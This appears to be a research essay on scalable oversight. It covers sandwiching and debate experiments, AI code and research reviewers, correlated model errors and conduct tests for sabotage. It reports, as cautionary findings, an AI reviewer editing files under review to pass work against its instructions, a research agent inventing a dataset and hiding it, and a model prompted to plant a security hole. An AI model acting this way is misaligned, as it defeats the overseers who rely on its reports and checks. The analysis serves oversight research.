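*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind, run at Anthropic. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept people from reading a story in full. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the help of a chatbot,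 which they could question freely, and then another 100 without it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57% | 49% |
| The model, with the best prompting tried | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Individuals using the model closed about 55% of the gap on exam questions and 63% on the stories. On both, they scored about ten points above the model's best result alone. They had learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation in between so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

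Participants saw the right answer after every question, which was an important departure from the design. This probably taught them little, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the work, but it did show them which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best of the five people on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model. They had a good reason, since someone who knows more than the model isn't a non-expert, but the exclusion also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

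The participants were also overconfident. On exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy was 75%. When the group's combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues didn't consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### Adding knowledge without checking anything

People can beat both their own score and the model's without evaluating any of the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives them an average score of about 48. The model gets 60% right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, they score 72 on average, which could be mistaken for successful oversight. With a model that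 is right 95% of the time, the same strategy scores 96.5, so the person adds only 1.5 points to the model's own score.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found signs of this strategy. On exam questions, participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same team, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern would be expected if people answered quickly when they knew the answer, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that cross-examination produced most of the right answers. Cross-examination may still have helped, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. On the stories, conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy.

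### Two studies with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, with questions that few participants could answer from what they already knew. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two options. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

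In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, questioned an OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers.

Participants gained less by correcting the model's errors than they lost by missing questions it got right. The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in all, and participants got the right answer in 72 of those cases, a catch rate of 38%. Their total score implies that they missed about 18% of the questions the model got right. To break even, they needed to keep that rate below 13%.

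Half the participants also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option, before questioning it. This group scored 73% and the other 69%, but the study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and those who read them were more often right when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last analysis, so it needs repeating, but catching more of a model's errors without a clear loss of overall accuracy would be valuable in safety work. Offering a £6 bonus for an effective way of questioning the model made no difference.

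The 72 successes are less encouraging on a closer look. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Looking for contradictions works on a confused model, but it would work much less well on one that was consistently mistaken or lying competently.

Participants in the second study had more time and could use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read an answer and supporting reasons written by GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points GPT-4 suggested they look into.

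The list didn't help. People scored 73% with it and 74% without it. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The suggestions may have been a distraction, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73% too. So people working with the model, which was right 75% of the time, did no better than either alone. The ten people's scores were spread about three times as widely as those of people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored below 60%. One possible reason is that most people who saw the AI's answer ended up accepting it, which would explain why their scores clustered near 75%.

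### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Participants in the second study became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching online, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in the second wave, where participants earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, an AI's answer about a contract dispute might rest on four true statements and one false one. A person who looks up only the true ones grows more confident in the conclusion, although it depends on the false one. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence that it is wrong.

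The study can't show exactly how much of the rise these biases caused. Some questions may be hard because the easiest web pages to find point to the wrong option, which could mislead even someone who had never seen the AI's answer. A much larger group working without AI would help settle this.

Overseers can be biased even if they haven't seen the model's answer, as long as they can guess it. A researcher judging whether a model is aligned knows that it will probably claim to be. They have seen it be right about many other things, and their employer may hope it is aligned. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on people who already have such expectations, because a method that works for neutral judges may fail for biased ones.

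### Sending people only the cases the AI finds hard

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got better results than deferring to the AI by changing which questions people had to answer. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and these labels served as the expert answers.

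An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. If its confidence was above 0.62, its answer was final. Otherwise, several people judged the sentence and the majority decided.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
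| AI | 87.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise an unaided majority | 89.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise a majority shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

People decided only 280 sentences. On these the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided majority 71.3%, so people's decisions raised accuracy even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. This depended on the AI's confidence being a fair guide to its accuracy, and on the sentences it found hard being less hard for people. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is slightly inflated, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

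Routing by confidence does not catch errors the AI is sure of. The published figures imply that, in the best arrangement, about 125 of the roughly 170 remaining errors were in sentences no person saw. This may be acceptable for fact-checking, but it is more worrying in safety research, where the errors that matter most could be ones an assistant makes consistently.

### Why verdicts and confidence scores misled people

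Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of helping people with the sentences the AI found hard. A separate group of about 70 people tried each one, and another group worked unaided. The only one that raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, was showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference small enough to be noise. When people were also shown the AI's reasoning and verdict, they scored 84–86% if the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people if it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out.

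A verdict with only a confidence score also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, even though the stated confidence on these sentences was never above about 62% and the instructions warned that the verdict could be wrong. A verdict without reasoning or a score did not make people significantly less accurate. People probably accept a verdict that comes with support because it looks like finished work and accepting it takes less effort than weighing the evidence again. Quotations leave the conclusion to the reader, and they can be accurate and useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

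Another group saw two complete write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. Whether or not the AI was right, they did no better or worse than unaided people, so they may have ignored both write-ups.

In a later round with the same pool of people, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores now lowered accuracy overall. People's individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over all the sentences, probably because of practice. Routing still helped, reaching 90.3% accuracy with unaided people.

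Practice, rather than the quotations, may also explain some of the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. The higher figure comes from a later round, and people who had taken part before could take part again. Similarly, a team's measurement of how much an assistant helps its reviewers may not hold months later, even if the assistant is the same, because the reviewers will have changed.

### Specifying software and judging debates

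Later work has applied sandwiching to communicating a person's wishes to a model before it starts work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) start with a user who can't write a professional software specification and requests a website in one sentence. Their system splits the project into small decisions, which the user makes by choosing between options or ranking them. Users can also answer that they don't know or don't care, and the system adapts later questions to earlier answers.

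When GPT-5 wrote the specification, the result met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with no conversation. The 54% improvement that Zhou and colleagues highlight comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary conversation to 0.554. But Gemini scored higher with no conversation (0.464) than after an ordinary one, and the improvement over no conversation was 19%.

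A language model simulated almost all the users in this experiment, and another model scored the main results. One human non-expert tried ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. The simulated users also had the full requirements from the start, so the experiment tested whether the system could draw out what they already knew. Overseeing research takes a different skill, because overseers have to notice mistakes in work they don't fully understand.

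Debate comes closer to that problem. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on debate with 507 people split between five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

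Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, people heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because a group that starts at 41.3% would gain almost nine points by tossing coins, and with about a hundred people in each condition, the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

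The results for groups are stronger. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also more informative here than in Recchia's second study. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

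All these scores are far below the deference baseline, the accuracy a person would get by asking a model and believing its answer. Five commercial models, which Carro and colleagues chose as weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, got between 84% and 93% of the same questions right before any debate. The gap shows how much of the debaters' knowledge the judges didn't gain, although deference isn't a fair alternative when the model may be lying, which is the situation debate is meant for.

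None of these experiments involved people judging safety research. *Tampered ML* (2026) used research tasks, but with AI models as judges, comparing pairs of experimental designs that differed by one planted flaw. Even the most capable models missed many of the flaws. The same pairs would suit a sandwiching experiment, with students as the non-experts and the planted flaw as the hidden answer.

### From known answers to unknown ones

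The most basic difference between these experiments and real oversight is that in real oversight no expert has the answer. Where experts disagree, as Bowkis and colleagues expect them to on some of the hardest judgements, researchers can't calculate how much of the gap to expert accuracy a method has closed, because they have no agreed answers to measure that accuracy against.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) offers a partial substitute for known correct answers when questions are too broad for any single expert. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be certain that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. A wrong answer will match the excluded option a third of the time and a right answer never will,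 so a model that picks the excluded option on 10% of questions is wrong on about 30%.

At that accuracy, researchers need nearly four times as many of these judgements as full answers for an equally precise estimate. They also need the right answer to be among the options and the specialists to be reliable. This could work for a diagnosis, but it is harder to see how it would work for determining whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims, since there is no list of specialists who could each rule out one possibility.

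The model may also be much further ahead of its overseers than in any experiment so far. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research on four kinds of oversight game, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. Debate did best at a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

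A model's errors may also be designed to persuade. In the studies by Recchia and Jain, the AI was trying to give correct answers, so its mistakes weren't designed to survive inspection. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which human advisers argued for answers that were often wrong. Judges made many of their errors because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Recchia and colleagues cite another experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. Even Jain's safest form of help, quotations without a verdict, depends on the assistant including the quotation that matters.

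Supporters of sandwiching can reply that an experiment doesn't have to match the future exactly to be informative. Bowman and colleagues hoped to find methods that work at the first attempt on many kinds of task and with increasingly capable models. Suppose one method closes 60% of the gap when secondary-school students oversee a model on university physics, and does equally well on law and with a much stronger model. Researchers could then reasonably expect it to work on a gap somewhat larger than any tested. If it instead closes 80%, then 60%, then 40% as the gap widens, they have still learned roughly where it will stop working.

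This reply is correct, but it supports only modest confidence. By the arithmetic for clean records, a method that has succeeded on five different gaps has about an 86% chance of succeeding on a sixth of the same kind. Ten similar sets of trivia questions would count as little more than one gap. None of the experiments described here tested a single method on a series of widening gaps.

Researchers can also test overseers against persuasive errors by telling the model to argue for wrong answers, as happens automatically in debate. Bowman and colleagues see this as an advantage because even a well-behaved model will then imitate bad behaviour skilfully. But a model trained to be honest may argue for a falsehood less convincingly than a model with its own reasons for doing so. Overseers who are misled by the honest model would therefore probably be misled by the other one too, but those who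 aren't could still be misled by the more convincing model.

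## Using AI to review code and experiments

A researcher who runs several assistants at once will often have another AI model read the code and results first, and may look only at what it flags. OpenAI already has an AI reviewer check every proposed change to its code. The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer can see and do, and on whether it tends to miss the same errors as the assistant that did the work.

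### What a reviewer sees and what it returns

Suppose an assistant reports that a new monitor catches 90% of dangerous transcripts. A reviewer that has only the report can notice that the sample is small or that the results don't fully support the conclusion. If it also has the code, it may see that the script skipped every transcript over a certain length. If it can run the code, it may find that the monitor catches only 70% when those transcripts are included.

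Research reports often leave out problems with how an experiment was run. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes tests of two automated research systems. One of them, Agent Laboratory, used only part of the test data in one run and invented a dataset in another, and its papers disclosed neither. Human referees seldom look at code closely enough to catch such omissions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist says of one AI reviewer's finding that a human "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

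Reading the code isn't always enough. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) gave 22 models scientific papers with their code and asked them to find mismatches between the two. The best models found 46.7% of 92 real mismatches, all of which people had already reported publicly. Running the code would help, but researchers often don't release the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a run exactly. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found published code for 83% of them, but seeds or logs for only 38%.

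An AI reviewer usually returns a verdict and a list of findings. Its recall, or catch rate, is the share of real errors it finds, and its precision is the share of its findings that are real errors. If a reviewer finds eight of ten errors and raises four false alarms, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%.

As with auditing assistants, researchers can measure both by planting errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and counted the reviewers' false alarms on clean copies. But a clean copy may contain errors that nobody planted. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, read every flag on the supposedly clean reports and datasets in one set of experiments and found that some pointed to real defects. Counting those as false alarms would make a reviewer look worse than it is.

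### An AI reviewer for interpretability research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that runs the code. They built it at the University of Chicago on top of Claude Code. It receives the research plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report, and it fills in a pass-or-fail checklist, including whether each block of code runs and whether the conclusions match the recorded results. A fresh session of the model also tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the numbers, and another agent compares the reproduction with the original. Finally, an agent tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

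Bai and colleagues had MechEvalAgent review 30 interpretability projects three times each, counting a checklist item as failed if it failed in any of the three reviews. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, half by replicating known results and half by studying open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were published human work. For each project, one of three human experts also worked through the same checklist, rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalised. This took the experts 2.2 hours on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for AI projects and about an hour for human ones.

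MechEvalAgent and the human reviewers agreed on more than 80% of checklist items. The reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported another 51 that the reviewers had missed. In one project, the human reviewer didn't notice that an agent had calculated a key correlation from only the first 20 examples without disclosing it. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but it was 0.72 on the full dataset. Another project's report included the claim that the evidence "strongly supports" a proposed circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. The human reviewers also caught some problems that MechEvalAgent missed, including a figure that an agent had taken from a single translation task and presented as an average over several.

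Bai and colleagues then restricted the reviewer's access. One version saw only the final report, and another could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45% on average, largely because these versions marked too many items as failed. About three quarters of the items passed in the full review, so two reviewers who each passed that share at random would have agreed more often, about 64% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because many items concern whether code runs or a result replicates, and a reviewer that can't run anything can't know that. But it shows that a model may return a confident verdict on a claim even when it has no means to check it.

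The comparison with people is also not fully independent, because the three human experts co-wrote the paper. Only one of them reviewed each project. They rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reviews above 4.7 out of 5, but they rated only one of its three runs, while its list of problems combined all three. Some of the 51 extra problems are probably minor. On the item about needlessly repeated code, MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on only 30–40% of projects, mostly because it flagged copied blocks of code that they accepted. That item could account for about 20 of the 51. The count is also uncertain, since averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 extra problems across the 30 projects.

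In early runs, the AI reviewer sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass doubtful work.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two overlapping lists of problems can give a rough idea of how many problems are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

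Bai and colleagues don't make such an estimate, but their counts allow one. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, or 77%. If it was equally good at finding the problems that people missed, its full list of 118 is also 77% of the total:

estimated total = 87 × 118 ÷ 67 ≈ 153

The two lists together contain 138 different problems, so about 15 would be on neither. This assumes that all 51 extras are real problems. If 20 of them are only complaints about repeated code, the estimated total is 127 and about nine problems are on neither list.

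A more serious weakness is that the estimate also assumes reviewers miss problems independently. If some problems are hard for every reviewer, the lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. One review found 56 of the errors, another found 64, and 35 were on both lists. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 102 errors, with 17 missed by both reviews, but the number missed by both was actually 65.

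If the method was equally far off for the interpretability projects, the number of problems on neither list would be closer to 60 than to 15. Researchers should therefore treat a capture-recapture estimate as a minimum, provided the problems on the lists are real.

### How accurate AI code review is

AI code review has quickly become routine. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code, and annotators preferred its criticisms to human ones. But Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. They trained a newer reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run code, which helped it catch more critical faults with fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

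The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures show that people found many of the comments useful, but they don't measure precision, because an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They also don't measure errors in the 64% of changes that received no comment. Trębacz and colleagues did measure recall, but only on faults that people had already confirmed.

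They deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In their account, a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15. If the error would take an hour to fix later, the comment is worth making only if it is at least 40% likely to be right. If the error would take 100 hours to fix, a probability of 0.5% is enough. A reviewer tuned for ordinary programming may therefore leave out uncertain comments that a safety team would want, for instance about a script whose scores will help decide whether to release a model. Users of OpenAI's reviewer can change the balance between false alarms and missed errors through its instructions.

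Tests on code with known faults show how much reviewers miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches, or small code changes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. Dong had GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, review code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. It read each item up to eight times, and an item counted as flagged if the model objected on any reading.

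| What the AI reviewed | Faulty items flagged | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Django patches, all models and effort levels (Shen and colleagues) | 41% | 9% |
| Short Python functions, eight readings (Dong) | 30% | 16% |
| Scientific code, one reading (Dong) | 62% | 20% |
| Scientific code, eight readings (Dong) | 73% | 36% |

The faulty patches and Python functions had already passed some tests, so their errors were unusually hard to see. The scientific code had passed none, which may be why the reviewer caught more. The Claude models accepted 65–78% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45–51% at high effort.

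Shen and colleagues found that about 17% of agents' Django patches that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. In 1,000 such patches, a reviewer with the average rates in the table would reject about 69 wrong patches and 71 correct ones, so only half of its objections would be right. About 11% of the patches it accepted would still be wrong. At around nine cents a review for the most expensive model, this is worth paying for, but it misses most of the errors. Two of the three authors work for a company whose software uses this kind of review, which makes their discouraging result more credible.

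Some of the misses are debatable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Dong had two AI models examine 57 faulty functions that the first three groups of reviewers had all missed, and the models judged that in 44 cases the instructions didn't specify what the function should do. A reviewer can't tell whether code does what its author wanted if nobody wrote that down. This is common in research, where plans often change during an experiment.

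The reviewer's instructions also affect what it flags. Adding one sentence that told it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty functions it flagged in one reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. With the scientific code, Dong at first presented each step as part of a whole research problem, and the reviewer flagged 69% of correct steps, sometimes because one step didn't solve the whole problem. The table shows the results after Dong named the step as the task. Recall had been 88% before that change, so some of the gain in precision came with more missed errors.

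Precision can also be lowest for the most serious findings. *scicode-lint* (2026) presents an AI-based tool that looks for faulty methods in published scientific code. On one set of papers, 62% of the tool's findings were valid, but among those it rated critical, such as test data leaking into training, only 24% were valid. Another AI model decided which findings were valid, so these figures also depend on that model's accuracy.

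### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

If one reviewer misses 20% of errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. When each reviewer misses a share m of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 4% of errors will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will. In Song's experiment, a correlation of only about 0.3 made the capture-recapture estimate badly wrong.

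Models from different companies can be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for correlated outcomes, the three together gave about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider set of six leading models, errors were about as correlated across companies as within the same company.

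Adding more models to a review panel doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. The sentences were often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But a researcher who sees nine models agree would probably expect them to be right more than 91% of the time.

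Shared errors between models may be a growing problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' wrong answers became more similar as the models became more capable. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of 0.07, but a very different reviewer is of limited use if it is also much worse. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best models alone scored 93.3%.

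These studies measured short judgements, and code review may differ, but Song's results are closer to the task. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material under review. In the main comparison, two reviews by Opus found 43% of the planted errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A program matched the findings to the planted errors, partly by keywords, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

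An ordinary program may be the most independent second reviewer. Dong tested research reports with two kinds of error. In 49 reports, a number didn't match the results file or the log. In the other 25, the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. A simple program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 mismatches but none of the other 25 errors. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. The program's failures are unrelated to the model's training, so adding it helps more than adding another model with the same weaknesses.

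### Do models favour their own work?

An AI reviewer may also overrate work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate.

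Style may explain part of this preference. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models chose Claude's code 63–64% of the time. When only one of two programs included a written description of what it did, Claude chose that program 84% of the time. After the experimenters made the programs' style uniform, no model showed a significant preference for its own code. Stripping comments and reformatting code before a review is therefore an easy precaution, though a reviewer may sometimes need the comments to tell what the code is for.

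Models may review their work too leniently in the same conversation that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code either straight after writing it or in a new conversation. The ratings were higher in the same conversation, especially for bad code. In one test, hidden instructions led a model to write a patch containing a security hole, and the model was five times as likely to approve the patch in the same conversation as in a new one. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself. The effect was also weak or absent when researchers inserted someone else's code into the conversation, so a developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of examples could miss the bias.

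Starting a new conversation removes this bias but doesn't make a model a good reviewer of its own work. In Dong's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed scientific code it had written and flagged about 26% of faulty steps and 18% of correct ones, so its objections were weak evidence of a fault. Haiku is also smaller than GPT-5.6 and ran with different settings, and any of these differences could explain the poor result.

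### The compromised compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme form of this problem involving compilers. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one.

Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in. He also made it recognise the compiler's own source code and add both alterations when compiling it. He could then delete both alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but any new compiler built with the existing one would still contain them.

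David A. Wheeler's answer, published in 2005 as diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an independent source. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, producing a new compiler whose machine code looks different but which should behave as the source code says. The tester then compiles the same source code with the new compiler. If the suspect compiler is faithful to its source, the result should match it bit for bit. A hidden alteration would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained a matching alteration.

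The second compiler may be slow and have other faults, as long as it translates this source code correctly and doesn't share the alteration. Similarly, an AI reviewer from another developer can be useful even if researchers don't fully trust it, provided it doesn't fail in the same cases as the assistant it checks. Researchers still need to test its independence, because coming from a different developer is weak evidence of it.

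Much of the strength of Wheeler's method doesn't carry over to AI review. Two faithful compilations must produce the same bits, so any difference needs an explanation, but two honest AI reviews of the same experiment will nearly always differ, and two that agree may share a mistake. Two separately written compilers would contain the same hidden alteration only through an unlikely coincidence or a conspiracy, whereas language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors overlap without anyone planning it. Wheeler's test also shows only that a program matches its source code, and someone still has to read that code.

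Researchers can get closer to his method when a task has an exact output. They could ask assistants from two developers to each write a scoring script from the same written rules, without seeing the other's work, and run both scripts on 1,000 transcripts. Wherever the scores differ, at least one script is wrong or the rules are unclear. Matching scores may still be wrong if both assistants misread a rule in the same way, so researchers should also score a few of the hardest transcripts by hand before looking at either script's results.

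## Testing whether the assistant cheats, conceals or sabotages

Reviewers and duplicate scripts can reveal an error in an assistant's work, but they seldom reveal why it is there. Tests of skill don't reveal the reason either, because they measure what an assistant can do when it tries. Two assistants might each find 95% of the faults in a debugging test, one because it misses 5% at random and the other because it ignores faults in any code that would help people monitor it. The second assistant would get harder to catch as its skill improved.

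Conduct tests examine what an assistant does when it seems able to get away with misconduct. Researchers give it a realistic task that includes an opportunity to misbehave, and often a motive. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so an AI model grades them first and people review the ones it flags.

### Four models in a simulated laboratory

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of this kind that used safety research as the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

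A second model, the evaluator, wrote the user's messages to each assistant and made up the output of every command. Souly and colleagues built this setup on Petri, but the standard version often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake output, so they made the setup imitate Claude Code as Anthropic's own researchers might use it. If the assistant refused the task or said it might be in a test, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

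The scenarios varied in four ways:

| Factor | Variants |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | Safety-related aims, such as weakening a model's drive to preserve itself or changing its values, or ordinary aims, such as improving its maths |
| Activity | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors |
| Threat of replacement | The research was on the assistant itself or on a different model |
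| Autonomy | The assistant worked alone or with a user |

Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related aims after seeing how early versions of two of the models reacted to such requests. In every scenario, an assistant that disliked the research could do it badly, leaving the model under study less changed or changed in a way the assistant preferred.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but people reviewed a subset of those and found that every one was a false alarm. In most, the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best. The researchers couldn't completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

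The study had no real cases of sabotage to tune the grader on, so the grader's catch rate is unknown. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem for plain cheating by building detectable shortcuts into ordinary computing tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent has taken one and no person or model has to judge. This method is harder to apply to sabotage, since a saboteur's only act may be as indefinite as choosing a weak experiment.

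### Assistants that refuse safety research

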